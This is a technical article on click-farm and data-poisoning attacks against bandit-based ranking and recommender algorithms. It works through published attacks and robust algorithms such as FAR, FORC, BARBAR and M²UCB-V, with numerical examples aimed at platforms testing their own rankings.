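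The strategic tradition assumes that participants have a specific goal, usually to be picked as often as possible, and that they respond to the platform's rules and to each other. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, where no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Its guarantees are about how participants behave, namely that under the right rules, honesty is each participant's best strategy or close to it.

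In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024), sellers describe their own items to the algorithm. Under the proposed rule, a seller who lies while the others are honest gains at most on the order of √T extra selections, where T is the number of visitors. For a million visitors, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *MESHA* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to a contest in which each arm misreports its features to be named the best.

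A platform may have to give up some reward to get honest reports. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies arms that can keep part of their reward. Its mechanism makes full disclosure an equilibrium, but secures the platform only the average reward of the second-best arm. Guarantees that assume sellers act in their own interests also don't cover outsiders, such as a former employee with a grudge, or sellers who misjudge those interests.

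Assuming that attackers are purely malicious also reduces accuracy. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) found that an image classifier trained to withstand every possible attack classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.1% for an ordinary model. They propose defending only against a chosen set of plausible motives. A small set reduces accuracy less, but may leave out the true motive. One of their examples is that online sellers will try to make their products look better, not worse. This holds only for a seller's own products, so a platform that relied on it would miss sabotage of rivals' products.

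A platform can combine the two traditions by using incentives to set the size of the manipulator's budget and the adversarial model to cover how the manipulator spends it. In the earlier promotion example, the extra exposure was worth $800 and each false review cost $17, so the seller could not profitably buy more than 47. On the site where anyone could post for $3, the limit was 266. The platform could set F to such a limit and then assume that the seller uses those reviews in the most harmful way possible.

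### Turning a click farm into numbers

Suppose the seller of product B hires a click farm of 50 workers for two weeks. Each worker has one account and visits the site ten times. The site has one featured place, which shows either product A or product B. The workers click on B when they see it and leave without clicking when they see A. The site gets 100,000 visits in the two weeks, including the workers' visits, and its recommender trains every night on data from 20,000 users.

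| Part of the threat model | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Promotion of B and sabotage of A | Leaving without a click lowers A's average |
| F | 500 of 100,000 | F counts visits, not accounts |
| C | At most 500 | One visit changes a click by at most 1 |
| Fraction of false records | 0.25% | 50 accounts among 20,000 users |
| Knowledge | Public rankings and the general type of algorithm | The seller can watch B's position |
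| Timing | After the platform's choice, and adaptive | Workers see the page, and the seller can redirect them |

A per-seller budget would not describe this farm, because it touches A's feedback as well as B's.

The actual corruption is probably smaller than 500, since some of the false visits match what real visitors would have done. With the true click rates of 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, and each product on show for half of the false visits, the expected change to the displayed product's clicks is

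250 × 0.75 + 250 × 0.30 = 262.5

The platform should plan for 500 rather than the lower figure, because it doesn't know which visits are false or how often the farm will see each product.

If the site has ten products, and four more sellers, including A's, each hire a farm of the same size, F rises to 2,500. A defence designed for 500 fake users then loses its guarantee. The adversarial model needs no other change, because it already treats all fake users as one entity and so covers sellers who coordinate. It may overstate the harm if the sellers' efforts partly cancel out.

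If the farms only promoted their own clients' products, the per-seller total would be 2,000. Feng and colleagues leave the best arm's budget out of this total because promoting the best product only helps the platform choose correctly. But if the farms can also sabotage, the same four sellers could aim all 2,000 visits at A.

The strategic analysis changes more, because each seller's best move now depends on the others'. *Planning Data Poisoning Attacks on Heterogeneous Recommender Systems in a Multiplayer Setting* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that research on data poisoning often assumes a single seller, although there are usually several. It models an attacker that moves first and anticipates its opponents' responses. Against one opponent, this attacker got its item into users' top three recommendations up to 11.4% more often than earlier methods did.

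Sellers may also cooperate. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) shows that arms (here, sellers) that exchange information can share the market, so that the platform picks each of them about equally often and receives very little of the value they produce. This works against any algorithm with low regret, as long as the best arm is not too far ahead of the second best. A guarantee that no seller gains by cheating alone does not rule this out.

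### Assumptions that make a threat model too weak

The most common gap in a threat model is that it covers promotion but not sabotage. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) leaves out demotion on the grounds that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others. That is reasonable for a recommender with a fixed number of places, where one item's rise pushes another out. But in a live system, it omits the withholding of clicks from the best product, which takes less effort than promotion and has a more lasting effect.

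Another mistake is to base F on the number of fakes the platform removes, because the learning algorithm has to tolerate the ones that remain.

An average can also hide how concentrated the false feedback is. The farm's 500 visits are only 0.5% of the total, but they would be half of the first 1,000 if they all came that early. Early feedback counts most in a live system, so a threat model should assume the manipulator can choose when to use its limited supply of false feedback and on which product.

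A platform should not rely on the secrecy of its system's design to limit attackers. In the 2021 paper on deep learning recommenders, the attackers had to guess the system's architecture, and attacks built on one architecture also worked on others. A platform also should not assume that a manipulator will keep repeating the same pattern.

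## Testing how few false clicks can capture a live ranking

A manipulator has captured a ranking when a weaker product stays on top long after the false feedback has stopped, even though real users keep clicking honestly. Golrezaei and colleagues proved that a few fake users can do this to UCB and to the list-ranking algorithms built on it. The share of traffic that must come from fake users shrinks toward zero as the platform grows.

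### A proof with two products

In the example, everyone who sees product one clicks on it, and half of those who see product two click on it. Users look only at the product in first place and then leave, so the platform learns nothing about the one in second place. The confidence radius is √(ln T / n) for T visitors and n views, which is narrower than in the earlier UCB example.

The manipulator controls the first 4(ln T)² of T visits. When T is one million, that is about 763 visits, or under 0.1% of the traffic, split into two phases of about 382 each.

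In the first phase, the fake visitors click on nothing. UCB shows whichever product has had fewer views, so the two take turns. Each ends up with 191 views, an average of zero and a score of about 0.27.

In the second phase, the fake visitors click on product two whenever they see it and never on product one. The first click puts product two ahead, and UCB shows it to all the remaining fake visitors. Product two finishes with about 381 clicks in 572 views, an average of 0.67, while product one's score is still about 0.27.

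From then on, all visitors are real and half of them click on product two, so its average falls from 0.67 towards 0.50 and almost certainly never gets near 0.27. Even right after the attack, more than 800 real users in a row would have to ignore product two before product one could return. Product one's score cannot rise, because no real user sees it. The platform loses half a click per visitor, or about 500,000 clicks in all.

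The proof gives the loss as

R(T) = ½ × (1 − 1/T) × (T − 4(ln T)²)

where 1/T is an upper limit on the chance that product one ever returns. The loss grows in proportion to T, but the number of fake users grows only with the square of its logarithm. At ten million visitors the manipulator needs about 1,039 fake visits, roughly a third more than before, and the platform loses ten times as much.

The theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as T becomes large. Its proof assumes at least e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) visitors, so the figures for one million are only an illustration. The click rates are also extreme.

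Products A and B from the earlier examples, with click rates of 0.30 and 0.25, are more ordinary. Suppose that 100,000 users visit, that they again see only the top place, and that the platform uses the wider interval that Slivkins gives, √(2 ln T / n). A stays off the page if its score falls below B's true rate:

√(2 ln T / n) < 0.25, so n > 368

The manipulator must therefore view A 369 times without clicking. It must also view B 369 times, because the two alternate, and then click B about 123 times to raise B's average back to 0.25. These 861 fake visits make up 0.9% of the traffic and all occur before the first real user arrives. The platform loses 0.05 clicks per later visitor, or about 5,000 clicks in total.

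A smaller attack delays A's return but does not prevent it. If the 500-visit click farm from the threat model withheld clicks on 380 visits and clicked B on the other 120, UCB would try A again after about 2,900 real visitors.

### Why false clicks wear off and withheld clicks may not

The manipulator in the proof starts by withholding clicks because UCB soon corrects its estimate of a product it has overrated, but may never correct its estimate of one it has underrated and stopped showing.

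Suppose instead that all 763 fake visitors clicked on product two from the start. UCB would show product one only about 11 times before giving nearly every view to product two. After so few views without a click, product one would keep a score of about 1.12. Product two's average would start to fall from 1 as real users arrived, and after about 20 of them UCB would try product one again. The next real user would click on it, and product one would take the top place. Clicking too early fails because it prevents the views without clicks that would have pushed product one down the ranking.

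Experiments also show the effect of timing. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a manipulator who can add false records but cannot change real feedback. The manipulator waits until each rival has a certain number of records, then adds the lowest possible ratings. In a test with ten films, this made UCB choose the least popular one in 99.68% of a million rounds. When the researchers added the same number of false ratings at random times, UCB chose it in only 0.02% of rounds. Limiting the attack to ten false ratings per film at a time, with pauses in between, did not weaken it, so a platform that looks only for sudden bursts could miss it.

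They also prove how long the damage lasts. Suppose a rival has n records and its average has dropped far enough below a cautious estimate of the promoted item's rate. With high probability, UCB will not show the rival again before round

e^(n × δ²)

where δ measures the size of the gap. In their experiment δ was 0.2. At that value, 173 records keep a rival away until about round 1,000, and 345 keep it away until about round one million. Doubling the records squares the waiting time. Zeng and colleagues find similar weaknesses in two other common bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, and ε-greedy, which usually picks the current leader and occasionally a random option.

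All of this depends on the underrated product dropping out of sight. If users who rejected B went on to look at A in second place, A would collect honest clicks there, and its average would pass B's after about 2,500 real visitors. If half of those who rejected B left at once, A would need about 4,900 visitors to pass B. A shop with two products and two visible places is therefore fairly safe, but most marketplaces have thousands of products and only a few places that people see.

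Golrezaei and colleagues also simulated something closer to a marketplace, with ten products, click rates between 0.02 and 0.30, and users who look at the first four places. About 20,000 of the two million visitors were fake and tried to get products six and seven into the top four. The list version of UCB soon put them there and kept losing clicks at a steady rate until the end. The theorem's formula gives only 842 fake visits for two million visitors. The simulation used far more, so it shows that a more realistic list can be vulnerable but not how few fake visits are enough. Several algorithms fix this weakness, including FAR and FORC from Golrezaei and colleagues, and later designs by Ghaffari and colleagues and by Xie, Wang and Chen (2025) in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*.

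### Attacks on ranked lists

Other researchers have looked for ways to capture a list with fewer false clicks. Most of their bounds on the number of false clicks grow in proportion to ln T, more slowly than the (ln T)² in the theorem, but some of these bounds are for a manipulator with much more power.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume a manipulator who sees every real user's clicks and can change them before they reach the algorithm. They cover the cascade model and the position-based model, in which users look at each position with a fixed probability and may click on several items. They also give an attack that requires changing more clicks but works under general click models and without knowledge of the algorithm, if the algorithm would normally make only on the order of ln T mistakes over T rounds.

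These attacks delete clicks on some rivals but not all. A list of eight has room for seven items besides the promoted one, so the attacks pick seven at random and leave the clicks on those items alone. A cruder attack that deleted clicks on everything except the promoted item failed, even though the number of clicks it deleted kept growing in proportion to T. Most items in a captured list may therefore belong to sellers who had nothing to do with the attack.

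*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) proposes two attacks. In the first, the manipulator adds unattractive filler items to the catalogue and swaps them in for rivals in the list users see. Users ignore the fillers, and the platform counts the missing clicks against the rivals it meant to show. The attack works on any algorithm that would otherwise learn to show the best list nearly all the time.

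The second attack changes only clicks, and only for a short opening period. The promoted item gets a click whenever it appears, and no other item gets any. This works against BatchRank and TopRank, two algorithms that permanently fix the order of items once the evidence looks strong enough. With 50 items and a million visitors, the bound for BatchRank is about 11,000 visits.

UCB is harder to capture this way because it keeps revising its scores. Wang and colleagues tried two simpler attacks on three UCB-type algorithms. One attack only deleted rivals' clicks, and the other only added clicks for the promoted item. Each lasted 2,000 rounds, and neither worked. Deletion probably failed because the views were divided among too many items. With 50 items and five places, each item got about 200 views on average. In one of the algorithms, the confidence intervals were so wide that an item with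 that many views would still have scored about 0.6 without any clicks.

*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) captures UCB rankings by returning to the order used in the proof, in which the manipulator first withholds all clicks and then clicks on the chosen items one after another. The manipulator follows a fixed script and never sees other users' clicks, so a platform cannot stop the attack by hiding click data. The attack took just over 2% of 500,000 rounds. A simpler attack of the same length, which clicked on the promoted items from the beginning, failed. By the paper's formulas, about nine tenths of the manipulated rounds in the cascade version contain no clicks, so a fraud team that looks only for suspicious clicks would miss most of the attack.

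The table compares the main tests. All of them used simulated users, including those that took click rates from MovieLens film ratings.

| Study | What the manipulator does | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golrezaei and colleagues | Sends fake visitors | 10 products, 4 visible places, 2 million visitors | About 20,000 fake visitors captured the list |
| Zuo and colleagues | Edits real users' clicks | 16 synthetic items or 100 films, 100,000 rounds | Succeeded with roughly 30% to over 50% fewer edits than a simpler attack |
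| Wang and colleagues, first attack | Changes the displayed list | 50 items, 5 places, synthetic and film data | Worked on all five algorithms, though slowly on BatchRank |
| Wang and colleagues, second attack | Controls all clicks at the start | Same | Promoted item came first in almost every round on BatchRank and TopRank |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Controls all clicks at the start, following a script | 10 films, 3 places, 500,000 rounds | 11,265 manipulated rounds (cascade) or 12,811 (position-based) were enough |
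| Zeng and colleagues | Adds false ratings | 10 films, 1 place, 1 million rounds | Least popular film chosen 99.68% of the time |

Only the first attack by Wang and colleagues needs to alter the displayed list, which they suggest malware in a browser extension could do. But nearly every list contains rivals at the beginning, so the malware would have to be in almost every early user's browser. The manipulator would also need to get its filler items into the catalogue. An ordinary seller could not do all this. Editing real users' clicks is nearly as hard without access to the platform's click records. Zeng and colleagues call this kind of control unrealistic, since nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers.

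Fake visits and false ratings are much easier to buy. But the opening-period attacks require a click farm to control every visit until the attack stops, and real users normally arrive during that time. The simulation by Golrezaei and colleagues allows for this by making one in four early visitors real. For false ratings, Zeng and colleagues assume the manipulator can rate any item at any time, which fits an open review site but not a featured slot, where people can click only on what they see.

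The bounds are also more useful for estimating growth than actual numbers. For the list attack on one UCB ranker, the bound allows about 81 ln T / gap² rounds for each rival, where the gap is the difference in click rates. With a gap of 0.1 and a million visitors, that is more than 100,000 rounds per rival. A platform has to run the attack on its own algorithm to learn how many false visits it can withstand.

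### What to simulate

The set-up used by Golrezaei and colleagues is a good starting point. They drew click rates at random, at least 0.02 apart, and gave each visitor a three-quarters chance of being fake until the fake users ran out. A platform should use its own ranking code, its own range of click rates and the number of ranking positions its users actually look at. It can then raise the number of fake users step by step until the ranking fails, and compare that number with how many a seller could profitably buy.

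Each test should include an honest run and at least three kinds of attack with the same number of fake users: withholding followed by promotion, promotion alone, and the same actions at random times. If only the first attack succeeds, the weakness is probably the one in the proof. If promotion alone succeeds, the algorithm may be making permanent decisions too early, as BatchRank and TopRank do.

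Manipulation takes far fewer false views when it starts at launch. If A already had 10,000 real views at its true click rate, the manipulator would need about 4,300 clickless views to do what 369 do at launch. New products and new categories therefore need their own tests. Golrezaei and colleagues expect capture to be easier but less harmful when click rates are closer together, because fewer false clicks can reverse the order and the wrong order loses fewer real clicks.

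The simulation must also run long after the last fake visit. If a test of the 500-visit farm stopped after 2,000 real visitors, the farm would appear to have captured the ranking, although A would return about 900 visitors later. A short test can also make a vulnerable algorithm look better than a robust one. In the early rounds of the simulation by Golrezaei and colleagues, ordinary UCB lost fewer clicks than the two robust algorithms because it settled quickly on a ranking, even though that ranking was wrong.

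### Signs of a captured ranking

In a simulation the tester knows the true click rates, so the clearest measure of capture is the number of real clicks lost after the fake visits end. This total levels off if the ranking is recovering, but keeps rising at a constant rate if it is captured. For A and B, that rate is 500 clicks per 10,000 visitors. To help confirm capture, the tester can also check whether the best product has stopped getting views and whether the top of its confidence interval lies below its true click rate.

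The tester should count how many runs end this way as well as average the losses. An average loss of 500 clicks could mean that every run lost 500, or that one run in ten lost 5,000 and the others lost nothing.

A live platform doesn't know the true click rates, but it can estimate them independently by showing a small share of visitors a randomly chosen product in the same place. It can then compare the results with the stored averages. If it did this for 1% of the 100,000 visitors to A and B, each product would get about 500 random views. If the ranking were honest and had A on top, the platform would lose about 25 clicks by running the test. After the 861-visit attack, A would get about 150 clicks from its random views, while its stored record would show no clicks in 369 views. If fake visitors couldn't tell which views were random, they would make up less than 1% of the sample.

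Random views can also weaken the attack if the platform adds them to its records. Zeng and colleagues show that honest feedback on products the algorithm has stopped choosing dilutes the false records. They also show that if this feedback grows in proportion to traffic, the manipulator's costs may have to as well.

The comparison also protects honest sellers from being wrongly suspected of sabotage. Like a sabotaged product, one that people don't like will have a low average and few recent views, but it will also do badly in the random views.

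## Choosing a ranking algorithm that tolerates false clicks

If a platform's ranking stays captured in these tests, the platform needs a different learning algorithm. Some robust algorithms require more evidence before they rank one product above another. Others collect part of their evidence in a way that exposes it to few false clicks. The choice between them depends first on whether the platform can put a limit on F, the number of fake users.

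### When the platform can limit F

Once a product has had n views, F fake users can have shifted its average click rate by at most F / n. After 10,000 views, for example, 1,000 fake users can have moved it by no more than 0.1. Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), the first of two algorithms by Golrezaei and colleagues, widens every confidence interval by this amount. With K products and T visitors, the radius is

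√(ln(2K²T²) / n) + F / n

The square-root term accounts for chance, and the second term accounts for fake users. The second term shrinks faster than the first as views accumulate, so any fixed number of fake users has little effect once a platform has enough traffic.

FAR needs only pairwise comparisons between products to order a list, and it stores them in a graph. When one product's whole interval lies below another's, FAR draws an arrow from the worse product to the better one and never removes it. To fill each position in the list, it finds the unplaced products that have no arrow to another unplaced product and picks the one with the fewest views. In the paper's example, products two and four have no outgoing arrows. Product four has had 10 views and product two 15, so four goes first and two second.

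FAR defeats withheld clicks by preferring the least-viewed product. After the 861-visit attack from the earlier example, A has 369 views and no clicks, and UCB stops showing it. In FAR, with F set to 861, the term F / n for A is 2.3, which is higher than any possible click rate, so FAR draws no arrow. A has fewer views than B, so FAR shows A to the next real visitor.

Suppose that A and B have click rates of 0.30 and 0.25, that users see only one place, and that the observed averages equal the true rates. FAR draws the arrow between A and B once each radius is at most 0.025, half the difference between the rates.

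| F | Views each product needs, 100,000 visitors | Views each product needs, 1 million visitors | Clicks lost by then, 1 million visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,200 | 47,500 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 47,800 | 55,200 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 104,900 | 113,400 | 5,700 |

FAR shows A and B equally often until it draws the arrow, and the lost clicks come from showing B. On the smaller site, it never draws the arrow when F is 1,000, because that would take more than 200,000 visitors.

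FAR's loss is still small compared with the loss when attackers capture the ranking. On the site with a million visitors, the same kind of attack on UCB would take about 1,030 fake visits, and the platform would lose about 50,000 clicks. With F set to 1,030, FAR would lose about 6,000.

Golrezaei and colleagues prove that FAR's regret is O(log T + F), meaning it grows no faster than the logarithm of T plus the number of fake users. This form treats the products as fixed. The full bound multiplies F by K² and adds a term that grows as click rates get closer together. For the ten-product simulation described earlier, the bound is more than seven million lost clicks among two million visitors. The theorem therefore shows how the loss grows, but a platform has to simulate its own case to learn how large the loss is.

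The guarantee also depends on F being high enough. A reasonable starting point for F is the largest number of false clicks that sellers could profitably buy, from the earlier cost calculation. In the simulation, FAR allowed for only half the actual number of fake users and still found the right ranking, but Golrezaei and colleagues add that the narrower intervals made FAR more likely to settle on a wrong ranking.

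### When F is unknown

A platform that cannot estimate F can run several copies of the learner and give each a different share of the traffic. Lykouris and colleagues do this with active arm elimination, an algorithm that shows all products in turn and permanently drops a product once its interval lies below another's. A few early false clicks can make this algorithm drop the best product. In their scheme, the copy with the most visitors finishes first but cannot tolerate false clicks. The slower copies get fewer visitors, and so fewer fake ones. When a slower copy drops a product, every faster copy must drop it too.

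Suppose there are 64 fake users, and the platform sends each visitor to a certain copy with probability 1/64. That copy meets

64 × 1/64 = 1

fake user on average. The actual number varies. The chance that the copy meets none is 36%, the chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. With a small allowance for bad luck, the copy can treat its data as almost clean, and it can do so without anyone knowing F. The platform runs copies with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and one of them will suit whatever F turns out to be.

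This works because the platform picks each visitor's copy at random and a fake visitor uses up one visit whichever copy it gets. Malware that alters real users' clicks could be harder to stop, because it might identify the slow copy from the list on the page and make false clicks only on that copy.

The regret bound of Lykouris and colleagues multiplies the corruption budget, C, by the number of products and by the sum of 1/gap over the weaker products. A product's gap is the difference between its click rate and the best click rate. If the platform knows C, the bound no longer includes the factor for the number of products. Another version is for a platform that faces either no corruption or a known amount, and it matches UCB's guarantee when there is no corruption.

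The scheme doesn't carry over directly to ranked lists. Ten products can fill four places in 5,040 ways, so a learner that treated each list as a separate arm would take far too long. The learner also can't drop products that have to appear somewhere, or control how far down each user looks. Golrezaei and colleagues therefore combine the copies with FAR's graph in Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC).

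On a site with a million visitors, FORC runs about 20 copies, each with its own graph. Copy 1 gets half the visitors, copy 2 a quarter, and copy 6 one in 64. The copies share what they learn in both directions:

- An arrow in a slow copy also goes into every faster copy. If it contradicts the arrows there, so that the graph has A above B and B above A, FORC discards the faster copy and sends its visitors to the next slower one that remains.
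- Each slow copy also uses the faster copies' clicks, at a reduced weight. For copy 6, 64 views in faster copies count as one. This nearly doubles its evidence, but 64 fake users in the faster copies can add no more than one fake user's worth of distortion.

FORC's regret is O(F log T) for a fixed set of products, so not knowing F worsens the guarantee by a factor of log T. It can increase the time needed to separate two products by much more. In the example of A and B, with one visible place, 64 fake users and ten million visitors, the paper's formulas imply that FAR with F set to 64 would separate them after about 120,000 visitors. FORC's copy 1 would take about 360,000, and copy 6 at least 5.8 million. Copy 1 would almost certainly be right in this case, since 64 fake users are too few to matter among so many views, but the platform wouldn't know that without knowing F.

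In the simulation, though, FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR. FAR's intervals allowed for 10,000 fake users, whereas each FORC copy allowed for about four. In one run, false clicks had put the two promoted products at the top of copy 1 by visitor 50,000, while copy 4 had too little data to order them. By visitor 150,000, copy 4 had correctly placed product 1 above one of the promoted products. Copy 4's arrow contradicted copy 1's graph, so FORC discarded copy 1, and the ranking soon recovered.

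The theorem doesn't explain this success. With 20,000 fake users, it guarantees clean results only from copy 15 onwards, and copy 15 gets about 61 of the two million visitors, too few to rank anything. Copy 4 must have received around 1,250 fake users, far more than the theorem allows for, and recovered because real users kept arriving after the attack stopped. A manipulator who spread the same 20,000 visits differently might do more damage.

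### Adding the loss instead of multiplying it

In the guarantees for unknown F or C, each unit of corruption can cost many clicks when products are close in quality. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove this dependence for a single place. Suppose ten products compete, the nine weaker ones all have a click rate 0.05 below the best, and C is 500. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the multiplied term in the bound of Lykouris and colleagues is

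10 × 500 × (9 / 0.05) = 900,000

For Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR, the corresponding term is 10 × 500 = 5,000, on top of the ordinary loss from learning.

BARBAR never drops a product permanently. It works in periods of increasing length, called epochs, and estimates from each epoch how far every product is behind the best. In the next epoch, it often shows the products that seem close to the best and rarely shows the others. It then makes new estimates from that epoch alone, so a product that lost its place to false clicks always gets another chance, and the old false clicks are not counted in the new estimates.

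Gupta and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and the constants in the proofs are large. With only A and B, BARBAR as written would show both equally often throughout the first million visits, losing as many clicks as choosing between them at random. A designer would have to shorten the epochs and then test whether the algorithm still withstands an attack.

They also show how an adversary can make BARBAR lose on the order of K × C. Suppose everyone clicks on the best of K products and nobody clicks on the rest. If the adversary erases the best product's clicks for one epoch, all K products look equally bad. BARBAR then tests them all again, in an epoch about K times as long.

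*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) introduces BARBAT, which removes this vulnerability by fixing the length of each epoch in advance. BARBAT gives the weaker-looking products the views they would have had under BARBAR, and gives all the remaining views to the apparent leader. Because the leader may be the wrong product, BARBAT also requires stronger evidence in each successive epoch. This reduces the corruption term from K × C to C, but adds a term to the bound that depends on the number of products and the smallest gap, not on T. Unlike BARBAR, BARBAT doesn't need to know T in advance. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, 2025) independently removes the same factor of K.

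If the false clicks all come at the start, as in several of the attacks tested earlier, a simpler remedy is enough. Gupta and colleagues show that if active arm elimination discards all its data and starts again after 2, 4, 8, 16 visits and so on, the loss from the corruption is only on the order of C, even if nobody knows when the attack ends. The 861-visit attack would lose its effect at visit 1,024. The proof doesn't cover a manipulator who comes back after the restart.

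### Medians instead of averages

Ghaffari and colleagues designed M²UCB-V for ranked lists. It keeps UCB's method of scoring each product but replaces the average click rate with a "mean of medians". The algorithm randomly splits a product's views into groups and takes the median of each group. The median is 1 if more than half the users in the group clicked and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then averages these medians.

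The algorithm then converts that average into a click rate. In groups of five, the median is 1 for about 16.3% of A's groups and 10.4% of B's. The algorithm uses the binomial formula to find the click rate that would produce each share, 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B.

The formula also needs a value for C. To avoid asking for one, M²UCB-V runs learners that assume C is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, compares their results and drops those that do clearly worse. Ghaffari and colleagues prove a regret of

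O(K × C + K × ln T / gap)

This matches the best possible growth rate when nobody cheats, which FORC does not.

They tested M²UCB-V on 529 pizza restaurants from Yelp, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from LastFM, with lists of ten and 40,000 simulated visitors. In each run, an adversary reversed every click from the first 0% to 25% of visitors. In a representative set of runs, M²UCB-V had 97.35% less regret than a standard UCB ranker and 91.60% less than CascadeRAC, the robust algorithm by Xie and colleagues. It had 98.41% less regret than a version of BARBAR adapted to lists, which recovered late because it could use new clicks only when an epoch ended.

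M²UCB-V was also among the best with no false clicks, while CascadeRAC was the worst. CascadeRAC did slightly better on LastFM once 20% or more of the visits were corrupt. The tests left out FORC because it resembles CascadeRAC and has a slightly weaker guarantee, so they don't show directly how it compares with M²UCB-V.

Platforms should be cautious about these results, because medians work less well on clicks than on graded ratings. A few false clicks can change the median of a group that already has some honest clicks. If every group of five views of B contains one false click, the share of groups with a median of 1 rises from 10.4% to 26.2%, and the estimated click rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.37. A plain average would give 0.40, so the medians remove only a small part of the error. Other parts of the design may therefore account for much of the improvement in the tests.

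The algorithm also has trouble when clicks are rare. For 10,000 views of A, the proof requires at least 139 groups, or about 71 views in each. With groups this large and a click rate of 0.30, more than half the viewers click in only about one group in 5,000, so nearly every median is 0 and the algorithm can't tell A from B. Ghaffari and colleagues computed their click rates from users' ratings, so their rates may be higher than those on a typical shopping site.

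The proof doesn't cover the tests at high corruption either. When 25% of 40,000 visits are corrupt, C is 10,000 and K × C is about five million, far more than the number of visitors.

### Losses that no algorithm can avoid

Gupta and colleagues prove that when an adversary can corrupt C visits, any algorithm can lose on the order of C clicks, even if the platform knows C. Suppose everyone clicks on one of two products and nobody clicks on the other. On each of the first 2C visits, the adversary tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two products' results, which corrupts about C visits. Each product then gets clicks on half its views, so the platform can only guess which is better and loses a click on about half of these visits, or about C clicks in total. If C is 500, it loses about 500 clicks in the first 1,000 visits. If C is half of all visits, the platform never learns which product people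 prefer.

BARBAT reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors, but only against an adversary who acts before the platform chooses. Wang and colleagues designed algorithms for the stronger adversary who acts afterwards, for both known and unknown C.

Lykouris and colleagues show that learning as fast as possible on clean data also limits how well an algorithm can tolerate false clicks. If an algorithm's regret without corruption grows only in proportion to ln T, then for any power of T, such as √T, some adversary with a budget of about that size can make it lose about that many clicks. For a million visitors, √T is 1,000.

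Some algorithms seem to escape these limits because of how their regret is measured. Gupta and colleagues discuss Exp3, a bandit algorithm for fully adversarial conditions, whose regret grows only with √T regardless of the amount of corruption. That measure counts false clicks as successes. In the coin-toss example, Exp3 offsets its losses on real visits with gains on altered ones, but those gains are worth nothing to a shop. A platform comparing algorithms should therefore count only real users' clicks.

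Updating the ranking less often makes the unavoidable loss larger. Hu and Chen prove that with M updates at fixed times, an algorithm can lose at least on the order of

T^(1/M) × (K + C^(1 − 1/M))

For a million visitors, ten products and a C of 500, this is about 890 clicks with 14 updates and 7,300 with three, ignoring constants. A platform that retrains its ranking every night for two weeks is close to the 14-update case.

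### Comparing the methods

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. "Before" means that the adversary decides on its changes before the platform makes its choice.

| Method | Needs to know | Loss due to false clicks | Adversary | Ranks lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | F and T | K² × F | Up to F fake visitors, with any behaviour | Yes |
| Lykouris and colleagues | T | K × C × sum of 1/gap | Before | No |
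| FORC | T | K² × F × sum of 1/gap over all pairs | Up to F fake visits, settled before the platform draws a copy | Yes |
| BARBAR | T | K × C | Before | No |
| BARBAT | Neither C nor T | C | Before | No |
| M²UCB-V | T | K × C | Changes clicks after seeing the list | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | C in some versions | C, added or multiplied | Changes clicks after seeing the choice | No |

BARBAT has the best bound, but it fills only one place in the ranking. Hu and Chen extend it to pick several products at once, but they assume the platform gets feedback on all of them, which doesn't fit users who stop at the first product they like.

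For ranked lists, the choice is mostly between FAR, FORC and M²UCB-V. FAR is the simplest, and its guarantee doesn't depend on randomness hidden from the manipulator. It suits a platform that can keep F low, for example by requiring a purchase before feedback counts. FORC is better when F is unknown or may be large. M²UCB-V has the strongest test results, but a platform with low click rates should first check that the medians can still distinguish its products.

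### What caution costs new products

A cautious algorithm needs more views to recognize a good new product, just as it does to reject a bad one. Suppose product A has a click rate of 0.30 and has had 200,000 views when a new product with a click rate of 0.35 arrives. The site gets 100,000 visits a week and expects a million visits in all. It shows the new product to one visitor in ten, and A to the rest, until FAR's intervals for the two no longer overlap.

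| F | Views the newcomer needs | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,800 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 22,200 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 54,000 | 5.4 |

The better product takes more than three and a half weeks longer to reach the top place when F is 1,000 than when F is zero. In that time the platform loses about 16,000 clicks, and the new seller loses the sales those clicks would have brought. The platform can therefore gain a lot by estimating F more accurately. If it can show that nobody could profitably buy more than 100 false clicks, it can lower F to 100 and shorten the wait by about three weeks.

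The published version of FAR does not have the limit of one visitor in ten. It puts the least-viewed product first, so a newcomer gets the top place immediately and keeps it until there is enough evidence against it. This helps good newcomers, but when a newcomer is bad, many visitors see it first. A gets no views in the meantime, so its interval stops narrowing. With F at 1,000, a new product with a rate of 0.25 would hold the top place for about 76,400 visitors, compared with 20,800 if F were zero. A seller could also exploit this by relisting an old product as a new one, so the platform would have to carry the product's record over to the new listing.

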